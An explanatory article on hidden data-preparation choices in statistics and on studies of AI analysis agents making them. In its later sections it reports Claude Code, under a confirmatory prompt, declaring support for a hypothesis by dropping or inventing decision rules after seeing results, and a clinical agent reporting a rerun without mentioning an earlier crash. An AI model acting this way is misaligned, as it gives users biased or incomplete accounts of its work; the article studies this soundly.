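# Hidden choices in data preparation by AI analysis agents

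## How data preparation choices can change a result

An analysis agent is a language model that writes and runs code in a loop, reads the results and produces a statistical analysis without a person choosing each step. The user supplies a data file and a question, and the agent returns a report with an estimate, a written interpretation and usually a p-value. To produce the estimate, the agent decides which records to keep, which values to treat as outliers, how to build each variable and which model to fit. Competent analysts disagree about these choices, which can change the answer to the user's question. Social scientists and statisticians learned this by studying human researchers, well before AI agents did such analyses, and most of the vocabulary for discussing agents comes from that earlier work.

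### From the file to the number

Suppose a model is given a survey of workers and asked whether a training course raised their wages. The model writes a few lines of code to open the file. Another program runs the code and returns the output as text, which might include the column names and a count of missing entries, and the model uses this to write the next lines. It may find that several hundred people left their working hours blank and delete their records. It may also delete hourly wages of $900. After a dozen or a hundred such rounds, it fits a regression, reads off the coefficient and writes the report. The full record of the run, including messages, code, tool calls and intermediate outputs, is called the trace. Someone who reads only the report may never learn that the model deleted several hundred people's records.

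A fork is a decision with two or more defensible options. Analyzing the wage survey involves at least four. The agent has to choose whether the sample includes all adults, only people aged 25 to 54, or only full-time employees. It has to decide whether to keep every wage or drop outliers, the values that lie far from the rest, using one of two common cut-offs. It has to construct the outcome variable, hourly wage, by dividing weekly pay by either the hours a person usually works or the hours that person worked last week. It also has to choose a model, such as a regression with or without an adjustment for what each worker earned before the course.

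An analysis path is a complete set of choices, one at each fork, that leads from the raw data to a reported result. The specification is the sample, variables, model and method of inference (the procedure that produces the standard error and p-value) that the agent finally uses on that path. Every option at one fork can combine with every option at the others, so the number of paths is the product of the number of options at each fork. Three samples, three outlier policies, two wage definitions and two models make 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 paths. Adding one two-way fork, such as whether to delete people with missing hours or fill in an estimate for them, doubles that to 72. Ten two-way forks alone make 1,024 paths.

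Social scientists call the analyst's freedom to make these choices "researcher degrees of freedom", a term Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) introduced in *False-Positive Psychology*. In *Multicurious*, a guide to methods for exploring such choices, Short and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers can often defend a choice on methodological grounds but seldom have a strong theoretical reason for it.

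Some choices also change the estimand, the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. An agent that keeps only full-time employees estimates the effect of the course on full-time employees, which may differ from its effect on everyone. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) note in *Specification Curve* that an effect estimated with a control variable often means something substantially different from the same effect estimated without it, whereas switching between two algorithms for spotting outliers usually leaves the estimand unchanged. When two analyses disagree, it therefore matters whether they estimate the same quantity.

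### One outlier and two textbook rules

Two groups of six numbers can show the problem. Suppose group A is 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 30, and group B is 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18. Group A averages 15 and group B 15.5, so the means differ by 0.5. Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal spread, divides that difference by its standard error and gives a t of about 0.16, with a p-value of about 0.88. If the two groups came from populations with the same mean, a difference at least this large would appear in about 88 per cent of samples, so an analyst would not report a difference between the groups.

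The 30 looks odd, however, and an analyst may want a rule for deciding whether to keep it. One textbook rule removes values more than three standard deviations from the mean. Group A has a standard deviation of about 7.5, which puts the upper limit above 37, so the 30 stays. Another textbook rule uses the interquartile range, the distance between the points that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the sorted values. It removes any value more than 1.5 times that distance below the lower point or above the upper one. In group A those points are 11 and 14, so the upper limit is 14 + 1.5 × 3 = 18.5 and the rule removes the 30. Group A then averages 12, the difference between the groups grows to 3.5, t rises to about 3.4 and p falls to about 0.01. The difference is now statistically significant by the usual convention, which requires p to be below 0.05.

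The single value of 30 pulls group A's mean up towards group B's and triples the standard error. The three-standard-deviation rule could not have caught it, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation that the rule uses. In a group of n values, none can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For six values that limit is 2.04, and the 30 lies 2.00 standard deviations from the mean. A group needs at least eleven values before the rule can remove any. If an agent reported that it found no outliers in group A by this rule, the report would be true, but the reader could not tell from it whether the group contained an extreme value.

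The twelve numbers alone are not enough to determine which rule is right. If somebody typed 30 for 13, the analyst should correct it, but if 30 is a true measurement, deleting it throws away information about how variable group A is. Another option is a rank test, which uses only the order of the values. It keeps all twelve and gives a p of roughly 0.12. The two t-tests do not strictly contradict each other, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 6 without the outlier, which lies inside the interval of about −7 to 8 with it. But a reader who sees only one report will believe either that there is no sign of a difference or that there is a difference, depending on whether the analyst kept the outlier.

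Published research varies in the same way. Simmons and colleagues checked how researchers cleaned reaction times in roughly 30 articles in the journal *Psychological Science*. Some excluded responses faster than 100 milliseconds, others those faster than 150, 200 or 300, and others the fastest 2.5 per cent. Cut-offs for slow responses ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and several others were based on standard deviations. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so researchers can justify any of them after the fact.

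### The arithmetic of false positives

A false positive is a significant result where no effect exists. One test at the 0.05 threshold produces one 5 per cent of the time. Suppose an analyst runs k independent tests and there is nothing to find. Each test comes out non-significant with probability 1 − 0.05, all k of them do so with probability (1 − 0.05)^k, and the chance of at least one significant result is therefore

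1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

This comes to about 10 per cent for two tests, 40 per cent for ten and 84 per cent for 36.

The false-positive rate across the 36 paths through the wage survey would be below 84 per cent, because the paths are not independent. They share most of their records and much of their construction, so a chance pattern that makes one path significant tends to make similar paths significant too, and each further path raises the rate by less than an independent test would. If all 36 paths always gave the same p-value, the rate would be 5 per cent, as for a single test. The true rate is somewhere between the two, and the formula does not give it.

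Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 samples of random data with no effect in it, starting from two conditions of 20 observations each. They let an imaginary researcher make some common choices in analyzing the data, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses gave a p-value below 0.05.

| Freedom allowed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Choose between two outcome measures or their average | 9.5% |
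| Add 10 observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or not at all | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any pair or all three | 12.6% |
| Outcome measures and extra observations together | 14.4% |
| The same, plus gender | 30.9% |
| All four freedoms | 60.7% |

Correlation between tests lowers the false-positive rate. Choosing between outcome measures involves three tests, which would give a rate of 14.3 per cent if they were independent, but the simulation gave 9.5 per cent with two measures that correlate at 0.5. A researcher who uses all four freedoms finds a non-existent effect more often than not, and does so 21.5 per cent of the time even at the stricter threshold of 0.01. These rates assume that the researcher tries everything on the list and reports whichever analysis gives a significant result,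 so they measure what the freedoms permit and don't estimate how researchers behave. However, the list is short and leaves out other choices, such as excluding participants or trials.

To show that this danger arises in practice, the same three researchers tested a claim that cannot be true, that listening to a song makes people younger. Twenty undergraduates heard either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a control song. According to their birth dates, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, after adjusting for their fathers' ages (p = 0.040). This account is accurate, but it omits that there were 34 participants and a third song, that the researchers checked the results after about every ten participants, and that the p-value was 0.33 without the adjustment for father's age.

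### Error, p-hacking and forking paths

A misleading number can have three different causes, which call for different remedies. The first is error, as when an agent treats the code 999, which many surveys use for "no answer", as a wage of $999. No defensible analysis would include that step, and anyone who sees the code can identify the mistake.

In a specification search, the analyst tries several specifications and uses their results to decide what to try next or what to report. Each specification may be reasonable on its own. When the search aims at a significant or otherwise wanted result, it is p-hacking. Some people p-hack knowingly, but Simmons and colleagues thought that most do not. They blamed the combination of ambiguous decisions and a desire for significance, which leads analysts to see the choice that gives p < 0.05 as the appropriate one.

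*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes how data preparation can distort a result even when the researcher runs only one test. In its notation, T is the test statistic, y is the data and φ is the set of choices about exclusions, coding, control variables and comparisons. If the researcher fixes φ before seeing any data, the test is T(y; φ) and its p-value is valid. If the researcher computes the test under many versions of φ and reports the best result, that is fishing. TheGELMAN and Loken case is T(y; φ(y)), in which the researcher runs one test but its details depend on the data. Had the data come out differently, the researcher would have made other, equally sensible choices. A p-value is how often a procedure would give a result at least this extreme over repeated samples if there were no effect, and the procedure includes how the data guide the choices. Leaving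 this out of the calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Gelman and Loken take their examples from social psychology. One study reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink as other women. The researchers counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. Another study, published in the same journal that year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and discarded the rest. Gelman and Loken accept that the clothing researchers did not search through many analyses for a positive result. But they point out that if red had been common in the first days of the cycle, the researchers could have used the other study's convention and felt that they were following the literature. If only pink had shown a pattern, a paper about pink would have fitted the theory as well. Rubin (2017), in a paper on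 *The garden of forking paths*, gives a simpler example. A researcher drops a questionnaire item if it lowers the scale's internal consistency in the current sample, but might have kept it with another sample from the same population.

In a forking-paths problem, the researcher runs only one test, but might have prepared the data differently had the values been different. This is easy to confuse with ordinary multiple testing, in which the researcher runs many regressions and reports the significant ones. *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, includes a question from an economics student, Michael Wiebe, who had confused the two. Someone who plots the twelve numbers above, sees the 30, deletes it and runs a single t-test has not searched through multiple results. But if the stray value had been in group B, where it would have widened the gap,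 the same person might have seen no reason to delete it.

An analysis agent is in this position by design, since it reads each output before it writes the next step. Gelman and Loken could only guess what the clothing researchers would have done with different data, but anyone can test an agent by running it again on an altered file.

How much these choices matter depends on the data. Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would not be a major problem where real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. They are concerned with small, noisy studies, where a chance pattern can easily be mistaken for a real effect.

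### How far human analysts disagree

Many-analyst studies, in which independent analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data, directly measure how much results vary. In the first well-known one, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams a file of 146,028 player-referee pairings and asked whether referees give more red cards to footballers with dark skin than to those with light skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Their odds ratios (where 1 means no difference) ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The teams thus disagreed mostly about the size and certainty of the effect rather than its direction. The 29 analyses used 21 different sets of control variables. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and their peers' ratings of the analyses did not readily explain the differences in results.

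In a larger study, teams disagreed about the direction of an effect. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams submitted 1,253 models with numerical results. A little over half of the estimates did not differ significantly from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative and 17 per cent were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and in 12 judged that the data could not test it. The organisers identified 107 decisions made by at least three teams and found that these explained little of the variation in results. They also report similar variation in a study of 164 finance teams.

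Each project used a single complicated dataset, and these may have been unusually hard cases. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) instead took a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. Their 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses, at least five for each study. Of these, 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite. For 34 of the 100 claims, every reanalyst agreed with the original. If each analyst had the same 74 per cent chance of agreeing with any claim, all five would agree on only about 22 claims, so some claims are much more fragile than others. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data.

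The estimates agreed less well than the conclusions. Only 34 per cent of the new effect sizes came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57 per cent within 0.20. Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they could not obtain or whose results they could not reproduce with the original method. The reanalysts had read the published paper, which may have drawn them towards its approach, though some may have wanted to find something new. Five analysts are too few to show the full range of defensible results for any one dataset.

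In *The analyst is a random variable*, the statistician Jeff Leek argues from this kind of evidence that a statement of uncertainty should cover variation in who did the analysis as well as variation in sampling. He sees this as difficult because most datasets only ever have one analyst.

### Showing the other paths, or fixing one in advance

The easiest remedy is disclosure. Simmons and colleagues would require any author who removes observations to also report the result with those observations included. For groups A and B, the author would report both 0.88 and 0.01. Two results are not enough when there are 36 or 1,024 paths.

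Multiverse analysis means running all the defensible analysis paths, or a large sample of them, and reporting the whole distribution of results. The name comes from a 2016 reanalysis of the fertility study that had used days 7 to 14. That study had claimed that a woman's cycle affects her religiosity and politics in opposite ways depending on whether she is single. Gelman recounts in *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* that researchers in this literature had assessed fertility in five ways, dated the onset of menstruation in three and classified relationships in three. The reanalysis crossed these options with rules for excluding participants and discarded contradictory combinations, which left 120 versions of the first of the study's two datasets. The original analysis of religiosity in that dataset had given p = 0.012, but only seven of the 120 versions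 gave a p below 0.05. In the second dataset, 88 of 210 versions did, and the result depended largely on how the analyst classed women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner", a choice that a better-worded question would have made unnecessary.

A specification curve plots the estimates from many specifications in order of size and shows the choices behind each one underneath. Simonsohn and colleagues include a specification if it fits the theory, should be statistically valid and does not duplicate another. Their main example is a disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five decisions produced 1,728 specifications. These decisions included which extreme storms to leave out and whether to rate a name's femininity on a scale or class it as male or female. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to twelve more, and most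 estimates had the predicted sign, but only 37 specifications supported the finding at the 0.05 level.

The specifications overlap heavily, so that count alone is not a statistical test. To build one, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffle the names among the storms, which breaks any link between name and deaths, and then estimate all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data. They repeat this many times to see what the whole curve looks like when no effect exists, and compare the real curve with the shuffled ones. According to *Specification Curve Analysis*, a glossary entry from FORRT, a network for training in open research, this use of formal inference and the style of plot distinguish the method from multiverse analysis.

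Neither method removes judgement. Someone has to list the defensible options, and a person who wants a result to look robust can leave out inconvenient ones or add near-copies of the favoured path. Giving every path equal weight is also a judgement, and a poor one if some options are plainly better than others. If a multiverse mixes estimands, some of its results will differ because they answer different questions.

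In preregistration, the researcher records the hypothesis and the analysis plan, usually with a public time stamp, before seeing the data. The analysis choices then no longer depend on the data (φ(y) becomes a fixed φ again), which restores the meaning of the p-value. Critics worry that preregistration discourages discovery. *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* answers that a plan is "a floor, not a ceiling", and that researchers can do further analyses once they have completed the planned ones.

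Preregistering an analysis does not make it more correct than the alternatives, however. Aczel and colleagues expect that universal preregistration would make original studies less likely to report stronger effects than reanalyses find, but would do little to reduce the spread of results among defensible analyses. For groups A and B, a researcher would honestly report 0.88 after preregistering the three-standard-deviation rule or 0.01 after preregistering the interquartile rule, without mentioning the other number. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest preregistering the whole set of specifications instead.

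## An immigration study rebuilt without its cleaning code

In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents the immigration question that had divided 73 human teams. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.5. In one experiment, the agents had to reproduce a published study from varying amounts of information about its methods. In another, they designed their own analyses, sometimes under instructions that favoured one answer.

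### Reproducing 72 coefficients

David Brady and Ryan Finnigan published the original study in 2014 and found no general effect of immigration on support for social policy. They used the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which surveys people in many countries about whether the government should be responsible for things such as jobs, health care and housing. Two of the study's tables contain 72 coefficients for characteristics of countries, such as immigration. The tables give each coefficient as an odds ratio, with a z-score (the underlying estimate divided by its standard error) and stars for its significance level.

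The agents received the survey data and one of five sets of information. The first contained only the research question. The second added the methods text, and the third added the published results. The fourth included the original code, written for the statistics program Stata, and the fifth was the complete package with web access. An exact match required the same significance stars, and the same odds ratio and z-score to three decimal places.

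Without the code, Claude Code exactly matched fewer than 1 per cent of the coefficients on average, whatever else it received. Codex averaged 39.4 per cent when it had both the methods and the published results, but its runs varied widely. Two of five runs reproduced nearly everything, one recovered most of the odds ratios, and two recovered almost nothing. (The paper gives the number of runs as five in one place and ten in another.) Alizadeh and colleagues report that both agents matched 100 per cent once they had the code. An earlier draft, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, mentions one exception and attributes it to a misprint in the 2014 table, which gives two stars to a coefficient whose z-score of 2.458 warrants only one.

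The agents did much better on a looser test that required only the right sign and significance stars. Without a description of the regression model, Claude Code passed it for 68.6 per cent of the coefficients and Codex for 77.8 per cent. With the description, they passed it for 92.5 and 97.8 per cent. Most of these reproductions were reliable enough to show roughly what the study had found, even though almost none of the numbers were exactly right.

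Human researchers also lose accuracy without the code. In *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) asked 85 teams to reproduce results from the same immigration study and randomly chose which teams received the code. Teams with the code obtained the same sign and significance for 95.7 per cent of results, compared with 89.3 per cent for teams that had only a description of the methods and results. They matched 76.9 per cent of results to two decimal places, compared with 48.1 per cent for teams without the code. The agents without code did about as well on sign and significance as the human teams without it. Exact matches are harder to compare because the agents had to match three decimal places.

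A companion benchmark gave the same two agents the original data and code for 221 reproduction tasks from four disciplines. The agents reproduced a large share of the findings, and Claude Code did substantially better than Codex. Subtle changes to the prompt could also nudge the agents towards specification search.

### Four choices missing from the paper

The earlier draft by Alizadeh and colleagues lists four decisions about constructing the sample that appear in neither the 2014 paper nor its online supplement. The Stata code specifies all four. Without it, an agent has to guess, and the guesses differed between runs.

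One decision is how to handle missing incomes. The 1996 survey file records household income as a number and uses 999,996 for people who gave no answer. Suppose nine of ten households report monthly incomes of 1,200, 1,400, 1,600 and so on up to 2,800, and the tenth does not answer. The nine incomes average 2,000. If an agent reads 999,996 as the tenth household's income, the mean rises to about 101,800, while the median rises only from 2,000 to 2,100.

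The mistake would also spoil a regression that adjusts for income, because the income variable would mostly record whether somebody had answered the question. In the invented sample, the mistake raises the standard deviation of income from about 550 to about 316,000. This shrinks the gap between the poorest and richest of the nine households from 2.9 standard deviations to 0.005.

An agent that avoids this error must still choose whether to drop the household, fill in an estimated income, or put the household in a separate "income unknown" group. Alizadeh and colleagues describe every guess they saw as a defensible reading of the paper, which suggests that their runs differed in choices like this one and that none contained the gross error.

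Another undocumented decision is how to code self-employment for people outside the labour force. The question hardly applies to pensioners or students, so their answers may be blank. An agent can fill in "not self-employed" and keep these people in the sample. If it leaves the answers blank, regression software usually drops the whole record, and the analysis then describes only people in the labour force. This changes the estimand and leaves pensioners out of a study that includes attitudes to old-age support.

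Education is hard to code because the survey changed its categories. The 1996 file has seven and the 2006 file has six, while the paper uses three: less than secondary, secondary, and university. An agent has to decide, for example, where to put someone who started university but did not finish, and apply the same standard in both years. This choice mainly moves people between education groups. It is unclear how much freedom the agents had here, because the paper's methods section lists the education coding among the details they received. They also received the codes that identify self-employed people, but apparently not the rule for people outside the labour force.

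The remaining choice is which country's indicator to omit. The regressions include an indicator for every country except one, the baseline. Choosing Sweden rather than Japan as the baseline changes the coefficients on the country indicators. This choice alone should not change the sample or the coefficient on immigration, because the two versions are equivalent models. It could matter indirectly if the software also drops a variable that duplicates information in the indicators.

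According to the draft, the agents' different guesses changed the number of people in the analysis by up to about 1,000 for each outcome. The draft attributes the gap in exact reproduction to the 2014 study's documentation, not to any limit of the agents. Supplying the code closed the gap, which is good evidence that missing information caused most of it. But when both agents had the same documentation, including the methods text, Codex recovered 58.1 per cent of the odds ratios and Claude Code recovered 17.2 per cent. Software may be part of the reason, as Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that some runs recovered Stata's estimation routine and rounding, while others used a Python version whose results differed in the third decimal place. Results also varied so much between runs that the difference between the agents could be due to chance.

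Other studies have the same problem. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) tested agents on a varied set of social-science papers without the original code. The agents reproduced a large share of the results, and many of the discrepancies came from variable coding, data filters and estimation procedures that the papers left out or described ambiguously.

### Agents that design their own analysis

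In the other experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on the immigration hypothesis, with ISSP data from five waves between 1985 and 2016. They told the agent to write a plan before any analysis and not to tune its results. At the end, the agent had to choose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support, or not testable. They also told it that earlier work had found no general effect, which may have biased even the standard condition towards a null result. For comparison, they drew 20 of the 73 human teams at random.

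| | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications in total | 342 | 359 | 1,058 |
| Planned, average per team or run | 9.8 | 18.6 | 20.3 |
| Delivered, average per team or run | 17.1 | 17.9 | 52.9 |
| Significantly negative estimates | 22.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| Not significant | 58.5% | 60.8% | 77.5% |
| Significantly positive estimates | 19.4% | 15.8% | 3.8% |

Claude Code delivered about three times as many specifications as Codex or the human teams. Codex stayed close to its plans on average, but its runs varied widely. Three stopped after two specifications, and one produced 58. The counts of planned specifications are rough. Alizadeh and colleagues multiplied the number of outcome measures in each plan by the number of immigration measures, which cannot give more than 21. This method leaves out alternative models and robustness checks, which Claude Code's plans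 listed at length, so some of the specifications that seem to exceed its plans were in fact planned.

Agents and people also prepared the data differently. Human teams turned the survey answers into a yes-or-no outcome in 64 per cent of their specifications. Claude Code did so in 1 per cent and Codex in none. Both agents controlled for GDP per head in every specification, while the human teams did so in 8 per cent. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with two Claude Code runs and one Codex run. The agents had instructions to focus on advanced welfare-state democracies, which may have encouraged a narrower sample.

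These comparisons rely on a catalogue of the agents' choices, which programs compiled by searching the agents' files for patterns. The catalogue does not always match the agents' plans. For instance, Claude Code's plans put the stock of immigrants and the flow of new arrivals in the same main model, but the catalogue lists no Claude Code specification with both.

A single run of either agent explored more options than a single human team, but repeated runs of the same agent varied less than the human teams did. Codex was especially uniform. A typical pair of its specifications shared 70 per cent of the choices that appeared in either one, compared with about 45 per cent for a pair from the human teams. Running one agent 20 times is therefore unlikely to produce the range of approaches that 20 independent analysts would bring.

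The agents' estimates mostly agreed with those of the human teams. For jobs, unemployment and income differences, statistical tests could not distinguish either agent's results from the human ones. Both agents' results did differ on the composite scale, an index that combines several of the survey's questions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that do not overlap. On the composite scale it was 0.38 for Claude Code and 0.35 for Codex, and both agents' estimates fell in a narrower range than the human ones. The earlier draft suggests that the agents kept building the scale from much the same questions, while human teams chose questions for a variety of theoretical reasons. If so, the narrow range reflects the agents' similar choices of questions and does not show that the answer is certain.

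Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether 15 major choices could explain why estimates differed within a run. These choices accounted for 22 per cent of the variation for Codex but only 1 per cent for Claude Code. The researchers attribute most of the rest of Claude Code's variation to finer details, such as random seeds and quirks of data preparation, but this is a guess because they did not measure those details separately. Still, the result suggests that a list of an agent's main modelling choices may not be enough to explain its estimates.

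### The design layer and the verdict layer

An agent that produces 50 estimates in a run still has to draw one conclusion from them. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore distinguish a design layer, where the agent chooses measures, sample and model, from a verdict layer, where it decides whether its estimates support the hypothesis. A decision rule can connect the two by defining which results would count as support. Some Claude Code plans included such a rule, for example requiring a significantly negative coefficient for at least four of the six outcomes.

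To see which layer a user could influence, the researchers repeated each agent's 20 runs under two altered prompts. One told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and favoured tougher immigration laws. The other, a confirmatory instruction, told the agent to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

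| | Standard prompt | Stated belief | Confirmatory instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: significantly negative estimates | 18.7% | 18.6% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: verdicts of support | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: significantly negative estimates | 23.4% | 26.5% | 24.7% |
| Codex: verdicts of support | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The belief stated in the prompt hardly changed the results. For both agents, the average effect went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The human teams most opposed to immigration averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for teams with neutral views. Beliefs in the prompt have changed agents' estimates in other experiments, so this result may not hold for other tasks or wordings.

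Some methods did change under the stated belief, but differently for each agent. Claude Code used simpler models and a wider set of countries. The share of its specifications that included Italy, for example, rose from 58 to 95 per cent. Codex kept much the same countries and used more elaborate models. Across all 193 entries in the catalogue of choices, the two agents' changes were essentially uncorrelated (r = −0.03). With only 20 runs per condition, no individual change was statistically detectable, so this pattern is only suggestive.

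One Claude Code run shows how a stated belief could affect the conclusion without changing the estimates. Under the standard prompt, the plan required four of the six outcomes to be individually significant, as well as three of ten sensitivity checks. Under the stated belief, the plan required only a significant result on the composite scale and four outcomes with the same sign. The composite result had p = 0.050 exactly, and the agent declared support, but the run would have failed the stricter rule.

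The confirmatory instruction had a much larger effect on Claude Code, and it changed the agent's conclusions far more than its estimates. Verdicts of support rose from 10 to 90 per cent, while the share of significantly negative estimates rose by about seven points, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### Does the bias lie in the interpretation?

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the instruction mainly affected the verdict layer. The change in verdicts is far too large to be chance, even with 20 runs. The claim that the estimates stayed the same is weaker, because a rise from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent is more than a third, and 20 runs are too few to show that it was only noise. Claude Code also changed its methods. The share of specifications that used ordinary least squares, the most common form of regression, fell from 60 to 22 per cent.

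A stable set of estimates also does not rule out selection. An ordinary Claude Code run produced about 53 specifications, of which about a fifth were significantly negative, so it typically had around ten results that seemed to support the hypothesis. An agent could give those results more weight and conclude that the data supported the hypothesis, without running any new regressions. P-hacking often works this way, and the distribution of all the estimates would not reveal it. Separating biased selection from biased interpretation would require knowing which estimates each conclusion relied on.

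Codex is also a less clear case than its verdicts suggest. Its share of significantly positive estimates, which count against the hypothesis, fell from 15.8 to 5.0 per cent under the confirmatory instruction. One would expect such a fall if the instruction had steered its choice of specifications, although Alizadeh and colleagues take it as a sign that the instruction did not. This change too could be due to chance.

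The proposed mechanism for Claude Code is rule omission, in which the agent leaves the decision rule out of its plan and can then count almost any mixture of results as support. Eleven of the 20 standard plans and eight of the 20 confirmatory plans included an explicit rule. Among the runs without one, at least ten of the 12 confirmatory runs reached a verdict of support, compared with two of the nine standard runs.

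However, missing rules cannot explain most of the shift. Under the confirmatory instruction, 18 runs declared support, and at most 12 of those can have lacked a rule. So at least six of the eight runs with a rule declared support, compared with none of the 11 under the standard prompt. The verdicts therefore changed whether or not the plan contained a rule, and chance could easily produce a fall from 11 rules to eight.

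The written conclusions give a better clue. Ten of the 20 standard conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, but only two of the confirmatory ones did. In one confirmatory run, the planned test on the composite scale was not significant, and the agent used a looser count of individual results instead. In another, the agent saw the results and then introduced a rule that counted 16 of 18 effects in the expected direction as support. A rule in the plan offers little protection if the agent can ignore it when writing the conclusion.

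When people do the analysis, their verdicts can also diverge from their estimates. In the 73-team study, the share of statistical results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. Those teams received no confirmatory instruction, so it isn't known whether they would have responded to one as Claude Code did. The experiment with agents shows that an instruction can reverse an agent's verdict without an obvious change in its estimates. It doesn't show how common this is, because it covers one hypothesis, one collection of data and two agents that behaved very differently.

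### A clinical parallel

In medicine, an experiment without any steering found errors at several stages between the data and the conclusion. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a dataset on 7,802 eyes with a form of macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, and compared the agent's work with a published analysis whose code was public. The agent wrote its own plan from a stated objective in nine runs and received a detailed plan in nine others, one of which failed completely.

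The agent was reliable at planning and simple summaries. All nine of its own plans chose suitable statistical methods. In each of the 17 completed runs, the median time until an eye reached good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years. The written results matched the code's output in nearly every run.

The runs were less reliable at selecting which eyes to include. For the analysis of time to good vision, seven of the nine runs that used their own plans kept 5,794 eyes, compared with 5,978 in the published analysis. Their code used a strict inequality, such as "more than" where the reference had "at least", and so dropped 184 eyes that lay exactly on a boundary. The mistake made little difference to the main result. Six of the seven runs reported a usable hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which eyes reached good vision. The published ratio was 1.434 for every five extra letters a patient could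 read on an eye chart at the start, and the runs' figures correspond to about 1.43 or 1.44.

When the agent received a plan with explicit eligibility rules, seven of the eight completed runs selected the right number of eyes. The agent made a more damaging mistake by including the number of injections in the regression, even though the plan said to leave it out and explained why. In four of the eight runs, the hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26, which roughly halves the estimated advantage of better initial vision. In the other four, it stayed at about 1.43.

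A faulty model could even look better than a correct one. One run split the patients' follow-up time into 83,088 intervals, compared with 35,949 in the reference. Its concordance, which measures how often a model ranks pairs of cases in the right order, rose from 0.749 to 0.867. The same run reversed the relationship between initial vision and how long good vision lasted. The agent called this result paradoxical in its summary but still presented it as a finding.

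Good plans did not guarantee good code. Wu and colleagues judged two of the agent's own plans the best, but these led to the worst results among the nine. One of the two specified initial vision as a continuous measure, but the code treated it as a set of categories and crashed. The agent then reported results from a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash. The report usually described the faulty output accurately, so a reader would have had to compare the code with the plan to find most of these errors.

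The study is small, with one model, one dataset and three runs for each combination of prompt and mode of use. Agreement with the published analysis is also an imperfect standard. Wu and colleagues checked that analysis and found that it violated an assumption of its regression model and did not account for patients who contributed both eyes. None of the original runs tested the assumption, but when told to run diagnostic checks, the agent did so in 17 of 18 later runs. Researchers had already cleaned the data by hand, so the agent did not have to deal with problems like the 999,996 code.

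## Market data: 150 agents choose their own measures

An agent has to decide what to measure before it can drop a record or fit a model. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, tested how much that decision matters by giving 150 agents the same data and the same six questions about how the market for one investment fund had changed over ten years. On trading volume, 90 agents found a clear rise and 60 found a clear fall. Gao and Xiao treat this experiment as a pilot. An earlier version of the paper, *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (March 2026), has fuller results.

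### Nonstandard errors

The pilot copies the Finance Crowd Analysis Project, an experiment with human researchers that Albert Menkveld and colleagues reported in *Nonstandard Errors* (2024). They gave 164 research teams a record of 720 million trades in futures contracts on the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large companies in the euro area. Each team tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed, choosing its own measures, filters and models. It then wrote a short paper with an estimate and a standard error for every hypothesis. The project involved 343 researchers and took about 27 person-years of work.

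A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if one analyst repeated the same analysis on new samples, while a nonstandard error describes how much it varies when different analysts work on the same sample. Menkveld and colleagues measured the nonstandard error as the interquartile range of the teams' estimates and found that it was about as large as a typical standard error. Someone who reads a single team's paper can see only the standard error.

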